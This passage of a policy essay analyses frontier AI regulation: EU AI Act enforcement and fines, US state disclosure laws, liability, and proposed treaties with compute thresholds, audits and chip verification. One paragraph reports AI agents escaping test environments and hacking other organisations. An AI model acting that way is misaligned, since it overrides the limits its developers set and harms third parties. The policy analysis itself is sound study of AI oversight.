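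In the example of the virus, the developer would have to run the tests that reveal the fault and then reduce the risk. The AI Act does not specify how low the risk must be before the model can go on sale. The EU filled part of this gap in July 2025 with a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after wide consultation. The code is voluntary, but following it gives companies a recognised way to show that they obey the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though the law still applies to it.

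The safety chapter comes fairly close to putting safety first. A signatory must decide in advance what levels of risk it will accept. It may keep developing, selling or using a model only if the risk is acceptable by that standard. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. It also sends the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, and in most cases it must have outsiders evaluate the model.

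The code therefore provides a trigger and an action, but the company defines the trigger and decides whether its own model has met it. A developer under pressure from a rival two months behind could rate its model's help with a virus as only "moderate". The AI Office can disagree, but probably only after the release and with less information than the developer has.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

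The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has only been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

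An investigation starts with a request for information. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. If that evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to the same 3% ceiling.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The recipients' names are not public, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The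 other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. This is a reasonable first use of new powers, although a missing summary is not the danger that worries most supporters of a safety treaty.

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. In October, the Commission asked the two companies about the incidents, including whether any victims were in the EU. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

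These proceedings would test a weak point in the AI Act, its exemption for research, because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the courts accept that, the Act will cover some of the most dangerous work developers do. Otherwise, a developer could run a hazardous model internally for months and come under the Act only when it decides to sell the model. A treaty would avoid this dispute by imposing duties from the start of training.

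Enforcement of the EU AI Act could be slow. Draft procedural rules would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft would also let companies see the case file only through outside advisers, which could protect rivals' trade secrets much as the chemical weapons inspectors' confidentiality rules do.

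Politics could cause further delay, since both of these companies are American and Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### A fine of eleven days' revenue

The largest fine for breaking the rules on frontier models is 3 per cent of a company's annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. A developer that earns €100 million a day, or €36.5 billion a year, would face a maximum fine of about €1.1 billion.

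Suppose this developer has the faulty model and must choose between a three-month repair and an immediate release. Its older models stay on sale during the repair, so it loses only the revenue from customers who switch to a rival. Three months is a quarter of a year, so this loss exceeds the maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue if more than 12% of the company's revenue disappears during the delay. The company also saves the computing costs of serving those customers, so if half of each lost euro would have been profit, the break-even point rises to 24%. If the developer also expects only a one-in-three chance of a fine, it falls to 8%.

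A frontier developer could plausibly lose 8% of its revenue by reaching the market a month after its rival. The deterrent is probably even weaker than this comparison implies, because the Commission bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year. For a company whose revenue has tripled since then, a fine of 11 days' revenue shrinks to less than four days' revenue. The fine may also come years later, and for a company that expects to earn 20% a year on its money, a fine paid in five years costs only 40% as much as the same fine paid today.

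Withdrawal from the EU market is a stronger threat than a fine. If the EU provides a fifth of the developer's revenue, the lost sales exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. One way to combine the two penalties is to use the 2019 race model with monitoring, in which a one-in-six chance of losing a round's earnings cancels the gain from skipping precautions.

Suppose a round lasts three months, and in that time a careful developer earns €5 billion and a careless one earns €6 billion. If the careless developer had a turnover of €20 billion in the previous year, the maximum fine is €600 million. Even if it is certain to pay that fine, it still earns €400 million more than the careful developer. If the Commission also bars its model from the EU for the whole round, it loses another €1.2 billion. Carelessness is then unprofitable if the chance of being caught is above about 56%.

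That is a lot to ask of a new regulator. If every large market barred the model, a one-in-six chance would be enough again, even without a fine. This is a fairly strong argument for a treaty, because the EU can take away only customers in its own market. A European ban also protects Europeans only partly, since a novice using the same model in another country could still make a virus that spreads to Europe.

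The AI Act reserves its largest fines for practices it prohibits. Since 2 December 2026 these have included AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A company that breaks this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Seven percent of annual turnover is about 26 days of revenue. The law can evidently stop a company without waiting for the company's own risk assessment, at least where governments agree on what is wrong with the product.

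### California, New York and Illinois

American states have regulated frontier developers mainly by requiring them to disclose information. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage.

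New York's law is now very similar, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee it.

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
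| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | None in this law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American penalties are tiny for a large company. One with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and the bad publicity from a state lawsuit is probably a greater threat to it than the fine.

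Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its published framework, which outsiders can otherwise only guess. Some draft treaties would go further and make an audit a condition of continued development.

California's law does better than the AI Act on models that developers use internally. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models, whether or not they sell them. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. These protections matter because a fault found before release may never become a reportable incident. In the example, nobody has been hurt and nobody has stolen the model, so the 15-day deadline would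 probably not apply, and the state might learn of the fault only from a tester willing to report it.

US federal disclosure remains voluntary. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for responding when an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary.

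### Who has to stop

None of the three states gives an official the power to hold back a model because it is too dangerous. California comes closest, though indirectly. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, breaking that promise violates the law. But the company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would also advise the company to promise less in the first place.

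A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it, and the final law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024.

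A weakness of both bans was that a developer could not have known in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. But state legislators passed them, so a duty to stop is not politically impossible. Both governors worried about driving AI companies elsewhere. A treaty might solve that problem, which no state can solve alone.

The European Commission is therefore the only authority under these laws that could order a frontier model off the market for safety reasons. It has to build a case first, and it acts on models that have reached customers or are about to. For the developer with the three-month fault, the AI Act makes releasing too early a serious legal risk, while the state laws mostly ensure that the public can read about the decision afterwards.

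### Liability and insurance

A developer that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to wait even if no regulator is watching. Courts can also impose far larger sums than the state AI laws allow. In October 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion under an ordinary consumer law for deceptive statements about privacy and other practices. Meta said it would appeal. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported that eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits the same month accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and that Texas then sued too. The courts have not yet decided these claims.

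Lawsuits like these can give disclosure rules some force, because a prosecutor can call a company deceptive if it publishes a safety promise and ignores it. The drawback, as in California, is that a vague promise carries the least legal risk for the company.

The difficulty for people who suffer harm is proving their case. Someone injured by an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury, while most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. The Law Commission of England and Wales has proposed treating AI systems as products and, where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, letting courts presume a defect unless the maker disproves it. A new EU directive makes similar changes for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

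Even perfect courts would not deter a company from risking a large enough disaster. Suppose the faulty model creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $500 million. If the three-month delay would cost it $1 billion, the company does better to release the model, even though waiting would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

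Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters. An insurer must set its price before anything goes wrong, and it could charge less to a developer that passed an audit or fixed faults before release. The developer would then bear some of the cost of a risky launch immediately. But the amount insurers can pay is limited too. American nuclear power companies must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the companies' liability at roughly that level. An epidemic could cost hundreds of times as much.

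Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when an AI system causes a small disaster that could easily have been a huge one, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of the huge one. A developer whose model helped to make a virus that infected only three people might then pay damages for having risked infecting millions. To set the amount, the court would have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, which governments and developers disagree about.

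## The conditional AI safety treaty: thresholds, audits and a power to halt development

Current laws mostly apply to a frontier model when its developer is about to sell it. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposed a treaty in March 2025 that would apply during training. Auditors would examine every model above a compute threshold, and a network of AI safety institutes would decide whether work on it could continue.

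Under the conditional treaty, a developer could train a model of any size as long as the institutes accepted the risk. The proposal never defines "conditional", but it describes rival plans under which development above some size is "unconditionally prohibited".

The treaty is still an outline, with no figure for the threshold. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and according to the proposal, it can work only if the United States and China both join.

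### One training run under the treaty

Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and an American developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶. The developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud company, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run will take 87 days and cross the threshold on day 29. The cloud company must check who its customer is and report, as well as it can, how much computing power the customer uses. The authorities should therefore learn of the run even if the developer doesn't report it.

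Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. They would check how easily a thief could copy the model's weights and whether the developer has sensible procedures for handling risks. They would also assess its "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff. At an AI developer, an auditor might ask engineers what happened the last time one of them brought bad news to a manager.

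A public institute would test the model itself, with access to its inner workings. This access could extend to reading the weights and retraining the model to see what it can do without its safeguards. The institute would run the tests during development, at intervals it had approved, for example on days 29, 58 and 87.

On day 58, the testers find that the model can help a novice make a virus. The developer may reply with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below an agreed level. American nuclear regulators, for example, say new reactors should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a partly trained AI model, so the institute would have to rely largely on judgement.

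If the US government judges the risk unacceptable, it must make the developer stop. If repairs took three months, the developer would still pay about $430 million for the chips it had rented for the run, at $2 an hour per chip, though it could recover some of that by using them to serve customers. The rival two months behind would face the same tests, so the developer would not necessarily lose its lead.

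Belfield suggests that national regulators may at some point have to approve frontier training runs before they begin. That would spare developers the cost of abandoning a run halfway, but regulators would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no model to test. Tests during training can miss abilities that appear only with further training, so a good result partway through is only mildly reassuring.

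### When the institute cannot tell

The proposal leaves a gap between two of its rules. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but governments must ensure a pause only if the institutes determine that it does pose one. If an institute cannot tell, the first rule is not met, yet the second does not require a pause. This could happen often, since the British institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

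Researchers disagree about who should have to prove what. Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still not help a novice in a laboratory. He wants tests that would persuade politicians and the public to support a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers provide positive evidence of safety, as other dangerous industries do. Ideally, they would have a developer show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this yet.

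If doubt about a run's safety were enough to stop it, most frontier runs would stop, and the conditional treaty would become a ban. Requiring evidence of danger before any halt would limit the treaty to dangers for which good tests exist. A workable compromise might be to let the institute halt a run for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, but require evidence to extend the halt.

The institutes may also disagree, and the proposal has no voting rule. The most revealing tests require deep access and security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. The others would have to accept its results, so China and the United States would each depend on the other's officials to judge the other's models. The proposal suggests international inspectors, but they would verify that states were following the rules, and the national institutes would still judge how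 dangerous a model was.

### The 2023 compute cap and its relatives

Most of the earlier proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed start from a compute threshold, and many add security requirements for developers above it. The proposals' lowest thresholds vary ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and none is higher than the EU's.

The plan with the lowest threshold is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which contains a full treaty text. Above its "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ operations, governments must regulate developers, for example by requiring outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴, nobody may develop, possess or use a model, for civilian or military purposes. The draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

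These limits were drastic even in 2023. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so customers already using the model would have had to stop. The lower threshold would have covered a huge number of developers, since a single server with eight of the chips in the example passes 10²¹ operations in under four days.

Miotti leaves the creation of an international agency to later negotiations. The agency would verify compliance, adjust both thresholds and study how to control very powerful AI. It could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. The same organisation would therefore produce the evidence and judge it, and scientists who had spent ten years on the project might be too easily convinced.

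Other proposals would also let a joint international laboratory build models that companies are forbidden to build. The conditional treaty gives such a laboratory no exemption. This seems right, because a dangerous model could be stolen from an international laboratory too.

Both treaties are weak on equity. Article VII of Miotti's draft obliges parties to collaborate in good faith on distributing the benefits of safe AI, but it sets no amount or deadline, so it could cause the same resentment as the nuclear treaty's promise of disarmament. The conditional treaty's provisions include no benefit-sharing, although the paper proposing it describes benefit-sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for joining.

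The 2023 draft would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had a frontier developer. A party could leave on six months' notice, two months more than Finke recommends. The draft's most practical idea is the Article IV requirement that each party prepare a plan for halting a dangerous training run and test it regularly. A government that had tested its plan would at least know which official had to telephone the data centre.

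Some researchers think any such treaty is out of reach for now and would rather strengthen the existing mix of voluntary codes, technical standards and summits. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty to which governments later add detailed protocols. To keep it from staying vague, they would list the planned protocols at the outset and set deadlines for negotiating them. The Council of Europe's convention suggests that this precaution is wise.

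### Why compute is the trigger, and how it wears out

A regulator can work out how much compute a training run will use before there is a model to test. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each fragment of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion fragments, therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can compare this figure with the number of chips and the length of the run. Only a few companies make the best chips, so governments can also track the chips and restrict who buys them.

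More compute usually makes a model more capable, but compute is a rough guide to danger, so the conditional treaty uses it only to select models for closer examination.

Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Suppose the developer of that 9 × 10²⁵ model spends another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on further training to improve its reasoning. The total is then 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the model needs an audit under a threshold of 10²⁶ unless only the initial training counts. Neither total includes the compute a model uses to answer each question, although using more of it can improve the model's performance.

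The larger problem is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a capability that once needed C operations needs C/gᵗ after t years. With a threefold yearly gain, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations needs about 10²⁵ after two years. Estimates of the real rate vary widely, and the choice makes a great difference:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
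|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |

Completing 10²⁶ operations in 29 days takes 100,000 of the chips in the example. At the threefold rate, a developer could reach the same capability in the same time five years later with about 400 chips. The draft treaty against superintelligence tries to solve the separate problem of finding those 400 chips.

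The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Miotti proposes that governments review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. At the threefold rate, a threshold that is right when reviewed will be three times too high a year later, but only 20% too high after two months. The conditional treaty would let the institutes make the change themselves, which should be faster than a vote among governments. But each cut also brings in more developers, and most of their models will be harmless.

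Another remedy is to combine compute with other measures. The number of parameters adds little, because it tends to rise with compute and is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure training data quality. Capability is closest to what people worry about, but it is hard to predict before training. The EU's method, a fixed threshold plus a power to designate smaller models, is probably the best available compromise, provided someone tells the regulator about those models.

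### Making safety worth money

A government that halts its leading developer gives up income, and the conditional treaty offers it little in return. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to give governments a stronger incentive. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. National regulators would supervise companies, and the organisation would check the regulators. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

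The idea comes from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. International bodies in these fields monitor whether countries have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). In 2015 the UN's aviation agency flagged serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea then blocked new routes by Thai carriers, including ones that had done nothing wrong. Thailand set up a new regulator, and the UN agency removed its warning in 2017.

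AI companies could face similar pressure. Suppose the developer in the example earns 30% of its revenue at home and 70% in other certified countries. If its government ignores the day 58 finding and loses its certificate, the developer could lose that 70%, far more than the EU's maximum fine of 3%. Other AI companies in the country would also lose their foreign customers, so they would have good reason to lobby for a strict regulator.

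In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually struggle to punish a violator together because each hopes the others will bear the cost. If the bans were already law, governments would have to coordinate to avoid imposing them.

Certification could also ease some worries about secrecy and fairness. Companies would deal mainly with their own country's regulator, so fewer foreigners would see their methods. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building an expensive institute of their own. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the system and the trade rules would give the rest a reason to join.

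However, the import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car's brakes. Trade bans would also work much better against a small country than against the United States, because any country that refused American AI would lose access to many of the best models.

Trager and colleagues leave military AI out, arguing that arms control will be slower and that civilian rules can serve as a test. This fits current practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur in national AI rules, and that governments often don't publish the rules they use instead. But an exemption would let the US government easily escape the treaty on day 58 by taking over the project, calling it military and carrying on.

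### Could the institutes stop a run in 2026?

The network of institutes already exists. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member, although several Chinese institutions do similar work.

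In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits its work fairly well. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, which advises outside testers on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. Institutes will need comparable methods to trust each other's results, but they would also need the means to act on those results.

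The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan, and says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The training run in the example would use up $10 million in about two days.

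With this money, the centre had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often on models with reduced safeguards, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. But Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their documents for the GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with finding none.

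All five major American developers let the US centre test models before release, but only under voluntary agreements (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). The British institute also depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it reported that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

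That month, news also emerged that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials had cleared them. Britain announced in October that its access was secure again, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported. When asked whether this would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A treaty would have to give at least one foreign institute the right of access to each model. Otherwise the network's judgement of an American model could come from the American government alone.

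**Independence.** In April 2026 the White House forced out the US centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Two former officials have since told the Associated Press that the White House asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs.

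Political control is dangerous for a treaty because an administration could approve a company it liked or halt one it disliked, and other governments would have no published assessment to check the decision against. They could not consult the American testing rules either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

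Neither the US government nor any developer is legally required to follow the centre's advice. When the US government restricted Fable and Mythos in June, the centre had apparently tested at least one of them only days earlier, but Transformer reported that the centre's findings had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers were fighting over. In any case, restricting access to finished models would not by itself stop a training run.

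The British institute has no regulatory powers, and the plans that Narayan announced in October would not give it any. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, told ITPro that the plans placed no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe but cannot halt a training run in an American data centre.

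American lawmakers have drafted a bill that would authorise $100 million for the US centre and let it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. To carry out the conditional treaty, Congress would also have to give someone the authority to halt a training run based on the centre's findings. If that person were the centre's director, a fixed term would help, since the centre has lost two directors this year.

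## The draft treaty against superintelligence: verification and measures against violators

The conditional treaty would let AI safety institutes decide, model by model, whether training may continue. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, think nobody can make that judgement safely, so their draft bans large training runs outright. It also covers how to find hidden chips and deal with a country that refuses to stop in much more detail than other proposals.

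The draft exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, followed in November 2025. It keeps most of the first version's text but gives power to different governments. Both versions describe their numbers as guesses.

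### What the draft would ban

Article I forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone on their territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No laboratory could safely test a model against that definition, so in practice the draft relies on limits on training compute. It presumes that any developer who exceeds these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

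The draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same threshold Miotti set for his moratorium in 2023. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the limit would be 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance and open their code and data to inspectors. Runs below 10²² would face no oversight.

These limits are very low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models, partly because the weights of many are public. The treaty's technical staff could also authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

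In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explained the caution by comparing AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge, so it makes sense to brake early.

### Why 16 chips

The draft would also require parties to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many university laboratories but almost no private individuals.

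One H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 16 chips together perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

At that rate, 10²⁴ operations take 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years. The paper assumes 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast, and gets two years. In either case, someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit would need years to break the training ban.

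The two limits depend on each other. With a training limit alone, inspectors would have no idea which buildings to watch. With a chip register alone, the owner of a registered data centre could legally train whatever it liked, and a large one would pass 10²⁴ operations within hours. The paper gives these times on its faster assumptions, along with its own rating of satellite images and its target dates for registration:

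| H100s in one cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Usefulness of satellites | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | High | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | High | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Some | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | None | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | None | Year 2 |

The last date conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives parties 120 days to find, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but according to the paper's own appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to take two years. Many parties would therefore be in breach by the fifth month, and the treaty's measures against violators can go as far as air strikes.

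### Who would be in charge

The two versions differ most over who makes the decisions:

| | Book version | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | Every council member |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | May start if the agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
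| Amendments | Any party can block them | The council decides alone |
| Regular budget | All parties contribute | Council members contribute |

The paper's version is more realistic about which governments matter, and it at least makes them pay. It is much worse on equity. A Brazilian university would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector to run 32 H100s for four days, and Brazil would have no vote on changes to the rules.

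Requiring every council member's approval would also let China and the United States each veto challenge inspections on their own territory. If the council does approve an inspection, the country must admit it within 24 hours. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. In the book version, eight votes out of 15 would be enough to send inspectors.

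The draft treaty partly makes up for the veto by directing both powers to run their own intelligence operations and requiring its technical body to share everything it learns with both. The two powers would certainly spy on each other anyway, so the useful part is a promise, borrowed from Cold War arms control, not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them.

### Finding the chips

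Sales records are the best place to start. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the main processors, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. Taiwan's disputed status would make it hard for Taiwan to join the treaty, but it already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

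Chips already in circulation are harder to trace. The paper estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1,000 of these, 1% of the lower estimate, were in one unregistered data centre, its owner could exceed the training limit in 12 days.

Satellites can find large sites, and this method needs little further development. In a 2026 article for Persuasion, Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, described how the Federation of American Scientists had used freely available images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Electricity use also reveals large sites. The chips in a 10,000-H100 data centre draw about seven megawatts, and a site that size needs a substation. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home.

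Both methods therefore fail for some sites well above the legal limit. According to the paper, sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, detection is uncertain at 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. The 400-chip cluster from the last section, which might be able to train the equivalent of a 10²⁶ model after five years of progress, may therefore go undetected.

For smaller clusters, governments would depend on sellers' records, on owners who obey the law, and on informants. The draft promises whistleblowers protection from retaliation, asylum for their families, and release from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. The paper rates whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors at every cluster size. That seems optimistic for a military project whose staff could face prison for treason and would benefit from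 asylum only if they managed to leave the country.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once chips are in a monitored building, inspectors must confirm that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. Physical surveillance is the most mature method. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using similar cameras to show that nobody has removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment. The same report notes that patterns of power use may reveal whether a data centre is developing a model or serving customers.

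Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. During a large training run, the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model, but they need to exchange very little data to answer users' questions. Slow connections would hold back training while leaving chatbots working. The restriction suits the training methods of 2025 and would stop working if someone found a good way to train over slow connections.

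Inspectors could also repeat some of a data centre's work. The owner declares what its chips did and gives inspectors enough information to rerun a small part. If the results match, the declaration is probably honest, at least about that work. In August 2025 Scher described this kind of checking as early-stage research with many details still to settle.

Ideally, the chips would report their own activity. Today's chips are not secure enough for that, because a government that wanted to cheat would own them and have plenty of time to tamper with them. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and reports no known significant progress since. In the meantime, Article VII requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot verify.

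*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher co-wrote, concludes that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, but that the vast majority of methods first require years of research. Both can be true only if governments are willing to rely at first on crude methods, mainly on-site inspectors and an off switch. The situation had barely improved by May 2026, when MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still listed early research on verification among the first steps for the United States and China.

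### Banning research

Better training methods also weaken these limits. If efficiency triples each year, after two years the 16-chip cluster could do in 81 days what used to take it two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold.

The draft therefore restricts research into training general-purpose models more efficiently, training models outside monitored sites, and improving AI chips. The treaty's staff would allow some of this research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Parties could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research.

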